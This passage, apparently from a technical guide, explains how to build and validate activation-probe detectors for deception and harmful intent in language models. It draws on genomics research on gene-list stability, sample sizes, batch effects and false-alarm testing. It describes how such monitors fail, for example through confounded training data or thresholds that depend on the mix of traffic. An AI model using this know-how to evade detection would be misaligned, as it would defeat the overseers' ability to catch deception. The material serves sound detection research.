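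Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, measured how much a probe's direction changes with its training sample. They trained ten logistic-regression probes to detect toxic responses, each on its own 500 examples from the same source. The cosine between two probes averaged 0.25 and ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33. If each direction is a shared part plus independent error, the shared part accounts for only about a quarter of its squared length.

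The differences between the probes' weights have to come from the training examples, because logistic regression with the penalty Wehner and Fritz used has only one minimum. They are therefore wrong to attribute the differences partly to training runs that settle in different local minima. Two probes can also have very different weights and still give most texts similar scores, so Wehner and Fritz's claim that such probes are less likely to fail on the same cases doesn't follow from the cosine.

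Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found a similar gap between directions from the same prompts. For each model, he looked for a direction that separated the activations of 100 harmful requests from those of 100 harmless ones. He did this once with the largest value of each coordinate over the request's tokens, and once with only the last token, just before the model starts its answer. In four small chat models, the two directions were about 73° apart (a cosine of about 0.3). Each direction still separated harmful from harmless requests when he applied it to activations pooled the other way, with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99.

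The last-token detector could be responding to the model's preparation to refuse and the other detector to harmful content, since earlier researchers had used last-token directions of this kind to switch refusals on and off. Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the activations and fitted new detectors. With the largest-value method, their AUROC changed by at most 0.02. He leaves open whether the two methods capture one underlying feature or two.

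He also found an angle of 73° in another comparison, with a worse outcome. He took the direction from Google's Gemma 3 before instruction tuning, the training that turns it into a chat assistant, and applied it to the tuned model, whose own direction was 73° away. Using the old direction lowered the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.92 and the true-positive rate at 1% false alarms from 75% to 18%. An AUROC of 0.92 is within the range that looked reassuring when he swapped pooling methods, so those directions could also perform badly when the threshold allows few false alarms.

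### Weighting the cosine by the data

Plain cosine gives every coordinate equal importance, but a coordinate that hardly varies can't do much to a detector's scores. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 1. One probe has the direction (1, 3) and another has (1, −3). Their plain cosine is

(1 × 1 + 3 × (−3)) / (√10 × √10) = −0.8,

so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. But the first coordinate typically moves each score by about 10, and the second moves it by only about 3. The two scores mostly rise and fall together.

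The Mahalanobis cosine, or weighted cosine, takes this into account. It is

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. In the example, the weighted cosine is

(100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 × (−3)) / (100 + 9) = 91/109 ≈ 0.83.

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores, because the formula's numerator is the covariance of the scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. A builder can therefore run both probes on the same transcripts and correlate the scores without computing Σ. Correlating scores also works for probes that read different layers or pool tokens differently, where comparing the weights directly makes little sense.

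If the scores follow a bell curve and each probe flags the higher-scoring half of cases, the probes agree on a fraction 1 − arccos(ρ)/π of cases, where ρ is the correlation between their scores. The table applies this formula to the example and to a second pair of directions, for which plain cosine similarity is wrong in the opposite direction.

| Two probe directions | Plain cosine | Weighted cosine | Same verdict |
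|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | −0.80 | 0.83 | 81% |
| (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1) | 0.98 | 0 | 50% |

The probes in the second pair look almost identical, but they agree no more often than coin flips would. Weighted cosine also depends on the dataset. If both coordinates had a variance of 1 on new transcripts, the first pair's weighted cosine would be −0.8 and the probes would agree on only about 20% of cases.

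In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested both cosines on probes for truth and lying in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained a probe on one dataset and measured its AUROC on another. They then computed both cosines between its direction and that of a probe trained on the second dataset, using the second dataset's covariance for the weighted one. In a linear fit across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, while the plain cosine explained 56%. Most plain cosines were near zero, whether the probe transferred almost perfectly or hardly at all. The model's activations have 8,192 coordinates, but the researchers estimate that they effectively vary along fewer than 200 dimensions. The other dimensions add noise to the plain cosine but have little effect on the probe's scores.

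*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) repeated the test with three models, several layers, and datasets on gender and general language tasks as well as truth. R² was above 0.93 in all eight conditions for Mahalanobis cosine similarity, but as low as 0.06 for plain cosine.

They also worked out why the relationship is nearly straight. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores on the two classes, divided by the typical spread within a class. If the classes are equally common and their scores follow bell curves,

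AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (This Φ has nothing to do with Nogueira's.) If the probe trained on the target dataset separates its classes very well, the weighted cosine is close to

s / √(4 + s²).

The weighted cosine and the AUROC are both S-shaped functions of s, and their bends are similar enough that plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line. Weighted cosines of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to AUROCs of about 0.50, 0.64, 0.79 and 0.97.

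The proof makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising. When a probe separates its own dataset almost perfectly, its score is nearly equivalent to the label. A weighted cosine with that probe is then roughly a correlation with the label, which is bound to track AUROC. The result is good evidence that weighted cosine is the right way to compare directions, but it doesn't replace testing on new data, because the calculation requires labelled examples from the target dataset, and with those a builder can measure the AUROC directly.

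The straight-line relationship weakens in several situations that builders of deception detectors are likely to meet. R² fell to 0.79 with difference-of-means probes. In simulations, it fell to 0.84 when one class was much rarer than the other and to 0.67 when the classes were hard to separate. Using only the covariance within each class lowered it to 0.83. Keeping only each coordinate's variance and ignoring how coordinates vary together caused the largest drop, from 0.94 to 0.002 in one condition.

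Two probes can also have a high weighted cosine because both respond to an irrelevant feature. If the first coordinate in the two-dimensional example reflected transcript length, the probes would still correlate at 0.83, because both would mostly measure length.

### Agreement between verdicts

Verdict agreement can be measured for any pair of detectors, including a probe and a feature list, but it is high whenever both detectors rarely flag anything, even if their flags are unrelated. Two detectors that each flag a random 1% of transcripts agree on 98% of them, because both leave nearly all transcripts unflagged.

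Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the detectors flag shares a and b of the cases, chance agreement is

p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b),

and with observed agreement p_o,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Suppose two detectors each flag 100 of 10,000 transcripts, and 50 of the flagged transcripts are the same. The detectors agree on 9,900 transcripts, or 99%. Chance agreement is 98.02%, so kappa is only 0.49. When both detectors flag the same number of transcripts, kappa equals Kuncheva's index, with flagged transcripts in place of selected features.

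Agreement at a threshold near the middle of the score range is a poor predictor of agreement at a strict threshold. The first pair of probes in the table agree on 81% of cases when each flags half of them. If each flagged only its top 1%, two probes with bell-curve scores and the same correlation would have only about 43% of their flagged cases in common. Even with a correlation of 0.95, the overlap would be only about 67%. A builder who intends to run a detector at a 1% false-alarm rate therefore has to measure agreement at that setting.

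Kappa can't reach 1 when two detectors have different alarm rates, however similar their scores. It also depends on the mix of cases, just as the breast cancer tests agreed more often when the sample included easy tumours. And it counts two detectors as agreeing when they miss the same deception. It therefore helps to count how many of the known deceptive cases both detectors caught, how many only one caught and how many both missed. Among the harmless cases, the builder can count shared and separate false alarms.

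### Which measure to use, and how to draw the samples

A detector's verdicts matter most, so the builder should set both thresholds to the same false-alarm rate and report kappa and the shared alarms on transcripts that neither detector was trained on. The correlation between scores is a useful supplement because it doesn't depend on a threshold. If the correlation is high but the detectors share few alarms, the strict threshold may be the cause. A low plain cosine is not a reason to reject either detector.

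An explanation that lists features needs a stable list. The builder should report Nogueira's measure at several list lengths, along with the size of the pool of candidate features, even when the detectors' verdicts agree closely. If the explanation relies on a probe direction instead, the builder should report both the plain and the weighted cosine. If the weighted cosine is high and the plain one is low, the probes behave alike on this data, but their individual weights are not a reliable guide to what the model represents.

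The samples matter as much as the measure. *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* describes the ideal as several datasets drawn at random from the same population, with a separate selection on each. Builders of detectors can often come close to this, because they can produce more transcripts:

1. Group the transcripts that share a source, such as a scenario template, a conversation or a fact. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built training pairs from 306 facts, each used once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to deceive. They kept the two versions together when they divided the data for cross-validation. If one version goes to each builder, the two samples have the same facts in common even though no transcript appears in both.
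2. Set aside some groups for comparing verdicts. Bajwa and Poesio gave no true-positive rate at 1% false alarms for test sets with fewer than 100 negative examples, because a single false alarm there already exceeds 1%. Even 1,000 harmless transcripts allow only ten.
3. Deal the remaining groups at random into two or more samples, so that no group appears in two of them. Keep the proportion of deceptive transcripts the same in each.
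4. Repeat the entire procedure separately on each sample, including the choice of layer, the filtering of features and the setting of the threshold. If the builder chooses the layer once on all the data, the samples are no longer independent. Feature lists also need a common dictionary, or a way to match features between dictionaries.
5. Run one of the detectors twice on the same transcripts. Rounding in the hardware can change some verdicts, and two different detectors can hardly be expected to agree more often than one detector agrees with itself.
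6. Compare the detectors, then deal the groups again and repeat. Averaging over many divisions reduces the luck of any single one, but it adds no new transcripts, so the spread between repeats understates the real uncertainty.
7. Do the comparison once more with samples from separately collected datasets. Random division of one collection can't expose quirks that run through all of it.

Splitting the data in half leaves each detector with fewer training examples than the final one will have, so the two detectors will usually agree less than two trained on separate full-size samples would.

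## Working out how many labelled examples are needed

The number of labelled examples a builder needs depends on how the examples will be used. Finding nearly the same features in a second set of transcripts usually takes far more examples than training a detector that works. To show that the detector rarely raises false alarms, the builder also needs separate harmless transcripts. Genomics researchers have published formulas for how many samples are needed to produce a stable gene list or an accurate classifier, but a builder should check the assumptions behind these formulas before using them.

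### How overlap grows with the number of patients

Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated how many patients each of two studies would need for their gene lists to overlap by half. For breast cancer, each would need several thousand, while van 't Veer's training set had 78.

The model starts from each gene's true correlation with outcome, meaning the one that a study of every patient would find. A real study of n patients measures this correlation r with some error. The calculation uses the Fisher transformation,

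z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which hardly changes small correlations (0.30 becomes 0.31) but gives every gene about the same amount of noise. The error in z follows a bell curve with variance 1/(n − 3), whatever the true correlation is.

Suppose that the true z values of all the genes also follow a bell curve, centred on zero, with variance V. A gene's measured score then has variance V + 1/(n − 3). A second study with different patients measures the same true score with fresh noise, so the only thing the two measurements have in common is the true part. The correlation between the two studies' scores is therefore

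ρ = V / (V + 1/(n − 3)).

Each study lists the genes with the strongest scores, positive or negative. The expected overlap is the chance that a gene in the top fraction of one ranking is also in the top fraction of the other. This has no simple formula, but a computer can work it out from ρ. For lists of the top 1% of genes, a correlation of 0.5 between the rankings gives an overlap of only about 10%. A correlation of 0.7 gives 23%, and 0.9 gives 51%. Lists that share half their genes therefore need a ρ of about 0.9, which requires (n − 3)V = 9, or

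n ≈ 3 + 9/V.

Researchers can't observe the true correlations, but they can estimate V by subtracting the noise variance, 1/(n − 3), from the variance of the measured z values. For the two breast-cancer datasets in the 2006 paper, V was 0.00445 and 0.0030, which means about 2,000 and 3,000 patients are needed. At these values of V, true correlations typically lie within about 0.06 of zero. With 100 patients, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.1, which is larger than the differences researchers are trying to measure. The model then predicts an overlap of 2–4%, close to the 2–3% that Drier and Domany quote.

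The estimate of V can be unreliable, because it is often a small difference between two larger numbers. In a liver-cancer dataset the estimate was 0.0082, so about 1,100 patients would be enough. In one of the lung-cancer datasets it was 0.00006, and the same formula gives 160,000 patients. An estimate so close to zero mostly shows that the study was too small to measure V.

### Overlap with the true list is a different quantity

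Two gene lists derived from noisy data overlap less with each other than either does with the true list. The measured score has variance V + 1/(n − 3), the true score has variance V, and their covariance is V, so their correlation is √ρ. A list recovers about half of the true top 1% when √ρ is 0.9, which means ρ is 0.81 and (n − 3)V is about 4.3. Reaching that level takes roughly 1,000 patients for one of the two breast-cancer datasets and 1,400 for the other, a little under half the number needed for two lists to share half their genes.

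Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany (2007), in *Ranking Under Uncertainty*, calculated this overlap with the true list for six cancer datasets and found that it reached about half only with around 1,000 patients. The figures of 1,000 and several thousand are consistent because they refer to different overlaps, and anyone quoting either should say which overlap it refers to.

Zuk and colleagues also compared list overlap with a gentler measure, the share of all pairs of genes that the study puts in the right order. If the true scores have standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation σ, this share is

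½ + arctan(s/σ)/π.

When the noise is as large as the true spread, a study orders 75% of pairs of genes correctly, but its top 1% contains only about 27% of the genes that truly belong there. With a V of 0.00445, the noise is this large at about 230 patients. The top 1% is mostly wrong because the cut-off falls where many genes have nearly equal scores.

### A test with 1,372 patients

Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight breast-cancer datasets measured on the same type of chip. Kim drew random groups of different sizes from the 1,372 patients, 200 times for each size, and listed the 100 genes most strongly related to survival in each group. The average overlap between lists was 1.33% with 100 patients per group and 16.56% with 600.

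Kim also trained classifiers on random groups of patients and tested them all on the same 100 patients, none of whom were in the training groups. Two classifiers trained on 100 patients each classified 83.3% of the test patients the same way. Agreement rose to 91.2% with 200 training patients, 94.6% with 300 and 96.5% with 500. The classifiers agreed on nearly all the test patients at sample sizes where the gene lists still had little in common.

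The classifiers were still poor. Their best average error rate was 34.66%, with 500 training patients. Guessing would have been wrong half the time, since good and poor outcomes were equally common in the test. If two classifiers each misclassify 35% of patients and disagree on only 3.5%, they both misclassify the same 33%. High agreement between two detectors can therefore mean that they make the same mistakes.

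Restricting the data to one type of tumour lowered the error rate about as much as adding patients did. With 200 training patients and one of the three methods, Kim got an error rate of 38.71% for all patients and 35.92% when training and testing only on tumours with the oestrogen receptor.

Kim took the overlap figures as support for the 2006 model, which had forecast 20% at 500 to 800 patients. The support is weaker than it looks, because the groups were not separate. Two random draws of 600 from 1,372 patients have about 262 patients in common (600 × 600 ÷ 1,372), or 44% of each group, and those patients contribute the same noise to both lists. The correlation between the rankings becomes

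ρ = (V + 0.44/(n − 3)) / (V + 1/(n − 3)).

With the two breast-cancer values of V, this predicts an overlap of 30–37% for lists as short as Kim's, about twice what Kim found. Because Kim's groups shared so many patients, the 16.56% overlap between their lists suggests that lists from separate groups of 600 would overlap by less than 10%. The overlap may be lower than predicted because Kim ranked genes by survival analysis, in which the noise depends more on the number of relapses than on the number of patients. Shared patients also inflate the verdict agreement, since two training groups of 500 had at least 39% of their patients in common.

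### What if only a few genes matter?

Jacobovic (2018), in *Are Thousands of Samples Really Needed to Generate Robust Gene-List*, argues that the model's assumptions conflict with others that researchers commonly make about gene expression. One of these is sparsity, which means that only a few genes matter and most are unrelated to the outcome and to each other. Jacobovic proves that assuming the true correlations are independent draws from a normal distribution is incompatible with assuming that two given genes are uncorrelated. If expression and outcome are also jointly normal, the model's assumption that the genes' errors are independent can fail.

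If genes were uncorrelated with one another, the squares of their correlations with the outcome could not add up to more than 1. With a V of 0.00445, the squares for 5,000 genes would add up to about 22, so the genes must be strongly correlated with one another, and their errors will be correlated too. These correlations should have less effect on the average overlap between lists, which the model calculates one gene at a time, than on how far the overlap between a particular pair of lists can be from that average.

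The second objection affects the numbers more. The model assumes that the true correlations follow a bell curve, and this was tested by checking whether the measured z values did. Jacobovic simulated 20,000 independent genes, of which only 100 affected the outcome, all equally. The true correlations were therefore far from a bell curve, since the other 19,900 were exactly zero. But with 59 simulated patients, the measured values still looked like a bell curve because noise swamped the real effects. Simulations with 600 to 1,200 patients then showed that the model overestimated how many patients are needed to find the right genes.

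The error can be very large. In this simulation each relevant gene has a true correlation of 0.1. With 1,000 patients, that is about three times the noise, so about 54 of the relevant genes should make the top 100. The model predicts one or two, because V, averaged over all 20,000 genes, is only 0.00005.

For breast cancer, the bell curve is probably closer to the truth than 100 relevant genes among thousands of irrelevant ones, since more than a thousand genes passed the shuffling test described earlier. For language models, either could be closer. If a handful of features respond strongly to deception and the rest don't respond at all, the formula will greatly overestimate how many transcripts are needed.

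A builder can avoid the assumption by measuring the overlap between results from separate groups of transcripts, at several group sizes. The cancer researchers tried this too, but they had so few patients that the measurements fluctuated badly, and the overlap sometimes appeared to fall as the groups grew. The method also can't test groups larger than half the available patients. A builder who can generate more transcripts is better placed to use it.

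### A good classifier needs fewer examples

In *Sample size planning for developing classifiers using high dimensional DNA microarray data*, Dobbin and Simon (2006) asked how many patients are needed to train a classifier nearly as accurate as the best possible linear one. They concluded that 20 to 30 per class may be enough in many cases.

In their model, m informative genes each have different averages in the two classes, and all other genes are useless. Let d be the gap between the two averages, in standard deviations. The researcher tests every gene and adds up those that pass. If the classes are equally common and the genes are independent, the expected accuracy is approximately

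Φ((d/2) × √(m × s × t)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, s is the share of informative genes that the researcher finds, and t is the share of the chosen genes that are informative.

Suppose there are 50 informative genes, each with a d of 1, and a researcher finds only half of them and fills the rest of a 50-gene list with useless ones. The accuracy is still Φ(0.5 × √12.5), or about 96%. If a second researcher, using different patients, also finds 25 of the informative genes, the two lists would have about 12 or 13 genes in common, an overlap of 25%. The classifier can miss informative genes and still be accurate because the ones it includes make up for them.

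The favourable result depends on some genes being strongly informative. With a single gene and a d of 1.5, about 60 patients in total are enough to get within five percentage points of the best possible accuracy. Dobbin and Simon found that when d is only 0.2, either no good classifier exists or training one takes 500 patients or more. By the formula, even a perfect choice of 50 such genes gives only 76% accuracy, and a perfect choice of 200 gives 92%.

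If the measurements contain little information about the outcome, even the best possible accuracy is low, so a small study can get close to it and still produce an inaccurate classifier. This may have happened with Kim's classifiers. The calculation also covers only the average accuracy over many possible training sets. In one simulated example, the average was 92%, but the worst classifier reached only 79%.

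The builder needs more labelled examples when one class is rare. Dobbin and Simon suggest dividing the sample size for equal classes by twice the share of the rarer class. If 60 transcripts would be enough with equal classes and 1% of real transcripts are deceptive, the builder has to collect 60 ÷ 0.02 = 3,000 to get 30 deceptive ones. The builder can avoid this by deliberately collecting extra deceptive transcripts, but then needs a separate estimate of how common deception is in order to calculate the detector's error rate in use.

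### Applying the model to a list of features

The builder who picks 100 features from a dictionary of 16,384 might rank the features by their correlation with the label. No published value of V exists for this situation, so the table uses an assumed value of 0.02. This corresponds to typical true correlations of about 0.14, stronger than in the breast-cancer data. The table shows what the 2006 model predicts when two builders each use their own transcripts.

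| Transcripts per builder | Correlation between the two rankings | Overlap between the two lists | Overlap of one list with the true list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.66 | 17% | 33% |
| 500 | 0.91 | 51% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 63% | 74% |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 74% | 81% |

Half overlap takes about 500 transcripts, which is easy to collect, but near-complete overlap is much harder to reach. Once the lists are fairly similar, the share of features on which they differ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of transcripts, so halving that share takes four times as many. The number of transcripts needed is also inversely proportional to V. If V were 0.005, half overlap would take nearly 2,000.

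Detectors built on SAE features need more labelled examples because these features are inactive most of the time. Suppose half the transcripts are deceptive, and a feature fires on 1% of all transcripts, only on deceptive ones. Its correlation with the label is just 0.1. Among 500 transcripts, it would fire on about five. An unrelated feature that also fires on five has a 1 in 32 chance of firing only on deceptive transcripts. Among 1,000 such features, about 31 would look perfect by luck. The noise formula doesn't describe these measurements, because it assumes the same bell-curve error for every item. For rare features, the builder should count the transcripts on which a feature fires. Getting 20 of them for a feature that fires 1% of the time takes about 2,000 transcripts.

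Templates also reduce the amount of independent information. If a builder writes m transcripts from each template, and the scores of two transcripts from the same template have correlation c, then N transcripts are worth only about

N / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent ones. With 12 templates, 100 transcripts from each and a c of 0.1, the 1,200 transcripts are worth about 110. More transcripts from the same templates hardly help, because the total can never exceed 12 ÷ 0.1 = 120. Writing new templates does help.

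Similar arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many examples are needed for stable probe directions. Wehner and Fritz's toxicity probes, trained on 500 examples each, had an average cosine of 0.25 with one another. If the independent error in each direction shrinks in proportion to the number of examples, a cosine of 0.9 would take 27 times as many, or 13,500. A builder who only wants similar scores needs far fewer.

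### Learning curves for safety probes

A learning curve shows how accuracy changes as the training set grows. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 language models, using between 32 and a million labels. They built six new datasets because many public ones were too easy. On several public datasets, probes came close to their best performance with just 32 labels, because the words alone revealed the answer. A curve that flattens that early may reflect how easy the dataset is more than how good the probe is.

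The new datasets consist of minimal pairs, two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the true text says that a man served in the United States Army, and the false text says he served in the Marine Corps. The tasks also cover sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts that push a model to comply with such requests) and harmful requests hidden in data that an agent reads.

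Wu and Wei measured a probe's error E as 1 − AUROC and fitted the formula

E = F + (0.5 − F) × B / (B + D√N),

where D is the number of labels, N is the model's size in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and F is the lowest error a probe on that model can reach. With no labels, E is 0.5, which is guessing. Half the possible improvement arrives at B/√N labels, so probes on larger models learn faster.

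B was 3,400 for telling true statements from false ones with Qwen2.5 models and a probe that reads every layer and token. When each model was fitted separately, the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) needed 8,200 labels for half the improvement, and the largest (72 billion) needed 240. The single formula gives 4,800 and 400 for these two models, so it is only good for rough planning. B ranged from 400 to 3,400 across model families. Even with a million labels, the AUROC was only 0.82 for the smallest model and 0.944 for the largest.

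Which probe works better depends on the number of labels. On the 32-billion-parameter model, a simple linear probe on the last token did better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and the larger probe did better with more. On a mid-sized model, the larger probe has nearly thirty times as many weights to learn. A builder can also run the experiment on smaller models first, since formulas fitted to the smaller models in a family predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

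Other studies report needing far fewer examples. The mean-difference version of Llorente-Saguer's harm directions stopped improving at 50 examples per class, although an optimised version was still improving at 100. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models and tested them on 14 other datasets. Probes for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies typically got half their improvement from about 22 examples, while probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed about 164 to get half of theirs.

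The difference came mostly from how many kinds of conversation the training data had to cover. For any one kind, 7 to 11 artificial examples of that same kind gave half the improvement, whichever property the probe was meant to detect. But a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation scored an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for instruction-following. When kinds don't substitute for each other, the builder has to pay for each separately. Checkervarty suggests multiplying the need for one kind by

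1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T),

where K is the number of kinds and T is the average AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. The multiplier is 1 when transfer is perfect and K when it is no better than guessing. Suppose a builder lists five kinds of deception and measures a T of 0.7. The multiplier is 3.4, so if one kind takes 10 examples, the whole set takes about 34 for half the improvement. On real conversations the formula came within a factor of two of the measured multiplier for 12 of 14 datasets, but on artificial ones for only 8 of 13.

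Adding examples can make probes worse if the examples are the wrong kind. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote the instruction-following conversations from a general description, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.778 with 80 examples to 0.712 with 590. A prompt that described the kinds of test conversation raised the average with 590 examples to 0.879.

Estimates range from tens of labels to thousands, so a builder has no standard number to copy. The studies differ in their probes and in how hard their test cases are, and none of the tasks involves a model that deceives on its own initiative. Wu and Wei and Checkervarty also measure AUROC, which can level off while the true-positive rate at 1% false alarms is still low. A builder should plot a learning curve for the rate that matters in use, on data from the intended setting, and keep collecting labels while the curve rises.

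### How many harmless cases it takes to test for false alarms

A detector trained on 200 transcripts may need thousands more for testing. If its true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no alarms in n independent harmless cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, which is about 3/n. Zero alarms in 300 harmless cases therefore bounds the rate near 1%, with 95% confidence, and zero in 3,000 bounds it near 0.1%. Each alarm that does occur raises the requirement:

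| Alarms seen in the test | Harmless cases to bound the rate at 1% | To bound it at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

Planning for zero alarms is unwise. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would get through 300 harmless cases without an alarm only 22% of the time. A larger test that allows a few alarms is less likely to reject a good detector.

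These counts assume that the builder fixed the detector before the test. If someone tries twenty detectors on the same 300 cases and keeps one that raised no alarm, the 1% bound no longer holds. The cases must also be independent and resemble the traffic the detector will see. Three hundred turns from 20 conversations are not 300 independent cases, and neither are 300 transcripts from a dozen templates. A 1% bound on the rate per conversation requires 300 separate conversations.

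Published detection rates at 1% false alarms often depend on few cases. Llorente-Saguer tested on 750 harmless prompts, so the threshold for 1% false alarms depends on the seven or eight with the highest scores. With so few, the true false-alarm rate at that threshold could plausibly be between about 0.4% and 2%.

The share of real cases caught needs its own sample. For a rate p, Dobbin and Simon give the number of test cases for a 95% confidence interval of width L as roughly

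15.4 × p(1 − p) / L².

If a detector catches about half of deceptive transcripts, estimating that rate with a 95% confidence interval 20 percentage points wide takes 96 deceptive transcripts. The same formula gives an interval about 25 points wide for the 18.9% that Zhang and colleagues measured on 37 runs.

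## Removing confounders and technical effects from the training data

Collecting more transcripts improves a detector only if deception is what separates the two classes. If the deceptive transcripts also differ from the honest ones in source, topic or length, a larger training set lets the detector learn those differences more precisely. Genomics researchers had this problem because laboratories measured samples under different conditions and because patients belonged to subgroups that the researchers had not separated.

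### Batch effects

A batch effect is a difference in measurements that comes from how, where or when a laboratory took them. A new shipment of chemicals, a different technician or a change in the room's ozone level can shift the readings for some genes but not others. Normalisation, which adjusts the overall level or spread of each sample's readings, often does not remove these shifts because they affect only particular genes.

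Batch effects do the most harm when they coincide with the outcome. In 2007, geneticists reported that 1,097 of 4,197 genes differed in expression between people of European and Asian descent. Akey and colleagues then found that most of the European data was two years older than the Asian data, as *Adjusting for Batch Effects in DNA Methylation Microarray Data, a Lesson Learned* recounts. Samples from a single population, processed on two different dates, differed in even more genes than the two populations did.

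A blood test for ovarian cancer nearly reached patients after a similar mistake. It came from a study in which the cancer and comparison samples were mostly run through the machine on different days. The US Food and Drug Administration blocked the test until its makers could validate it further.

Someone building a deception detector repeats the mistake by taking every deceptive transcript from one dataset and every honest one from another. Any difference between the datasets then predicts the label.

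### Corrections that erase or invent a difference

The simplest correction is centring, which subtracts each batch's average from every measurement in the batch. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, explain what goes wrong when the groups are unevenly spread across batches. They model each measurement as

overall level + group effect + batch effect + noise.

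A batch's average includes both its batch effect and part of the group effect, so centring each batch removes some of the real difference between groups when their proportions vary across batches. Suppose dataset A has 90 deceptive and 10 honest transcripts, and dataset B has the reverse. A feature averages 1 on deceptive transcripts and 0 on honest ones in both datasets, and there is no batch effect. The dataset averages are 0.9 and 0.1. After subtracting them, the deceptive transcripts average 0.18 and the honest ones −0.18, which shrinks the difference from 1 to 0.36. If A were entirely deceptive and B entirely honest, centring would erase the difference.

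ComBat, a widely used correction program, also estimates an effect for each batch, but it pools information across genes to make the estimates more stable, which helps when batches are small. If users specify which group each sample belongs to, ComBat estimates group and batch effects together and subtracts only the batch effects, which would preserve the difference of 1 in the example.

The estimated batch effects contain errors, however, and each error shifts a whole batch in the same direction. If one batch is mostly deceptive, the shift looks like a difference between deceptive and honest transcripts. A test that treats the corrected data as clean doesn't allow for this. Nygaard and colleagues show that a batch with n₁ samples from one group and n₂ from the other contributes

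1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

to the effective sample size. In the example, each dataset contributes 9, for a total of 18. A test that ignores the batches puts 100 and 100 into the same formula and gets 50, so it understates the variance by a factor of 2.8. Even if no feature really differed, a test at the 5% level would flag about 24% of them, and a test at the 0.1% level about 5%. Collecting ten times as many transcripts in the same proportions wouldn't help, because both sample sizes would grow tenfold.

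Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version, in which several batches contained only one of the two. They found 2,011 genes whose expression differed when they corrected the data with ComBat before testing, but only 11 when they included batch in the statistical test. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* calls the second method the one-step approach. It is safer for selecting features, but it can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the dataset when each dataset contains only one label.

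Label-aware correction also needs the label of every transcript it corrects, so a detector can't use it on new traffic, and applying it to a test set leaks the labels.

### When a result depends on the other cases

Centring can also go wrong when the average comes from the cases under test. *A surprisingly tricky issue when using genomic signatures for personalized medicine* (Leek, 2015) describes researchers who subtract each gene's average across the test patients before they apply a signature. A patient's result then depends on who else is in the test set, a problem called test-set bias.

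Patil, Bachant-Winner and colleagues (2014), in *Avoiding test set bias with rank-based prediction*, demonstrated test set bias with PAM50, a 50-gene signature that sorts breast tumours into five subtypes. They classified 198 patients together, then normalised and classified them again in random groups of 2 to 120. In small groups, many patients changed subtype although their own data had not changed. The mix of patients also mattered, and in groups of 40 the results best matched the original ones when the share of tumours without the oestrogen receptor was close to the full set's 32%.

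The proportion of deceptive transcripts usually changes between testing a detector and using it. Suppose honest transcripts score 0 on average and deceptive ones 4, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. If half of the test transcripts are deceptive, the average score is 2. After centring on that average, a threshold of 0 gives false alarms on 2.3% of honest transcripts. If only 1% of real traffic is deceptive, the average falls to 0.04, and centring on it would raise the false alarm rate to 48% at the same threshold.

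One remedy in genomics is to normalise every new sample against a fixed reference set. The builder can likewise calculate the averages once, on transcripts from the intended setting, and store them with the detector. Patil and colleagues avoided averages by using a classifier that checks only which gene in each of five pairs has the higher expression within a tumour. Batch effects can still reverse the order of two genes, but other patients no longer influence the result.

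### Batch size and numerical precision

The hardware that runs a language model also affects its activations. In Khatri's study of 768 probes, changes in rounding and batch size (the number of texts processed together) altered 0.076% of verdicts when the text was identical, compared with 12.9% when the generated text had diverged. With 32-bit numbers, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

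The text diverges because rounding can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the model then continues from different text. With a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size made the two runs diverge by the twentieth generated token in 25% of cases. Where the tokens still matched at that point, only 0.15% of verdicts changed. Overall accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out.

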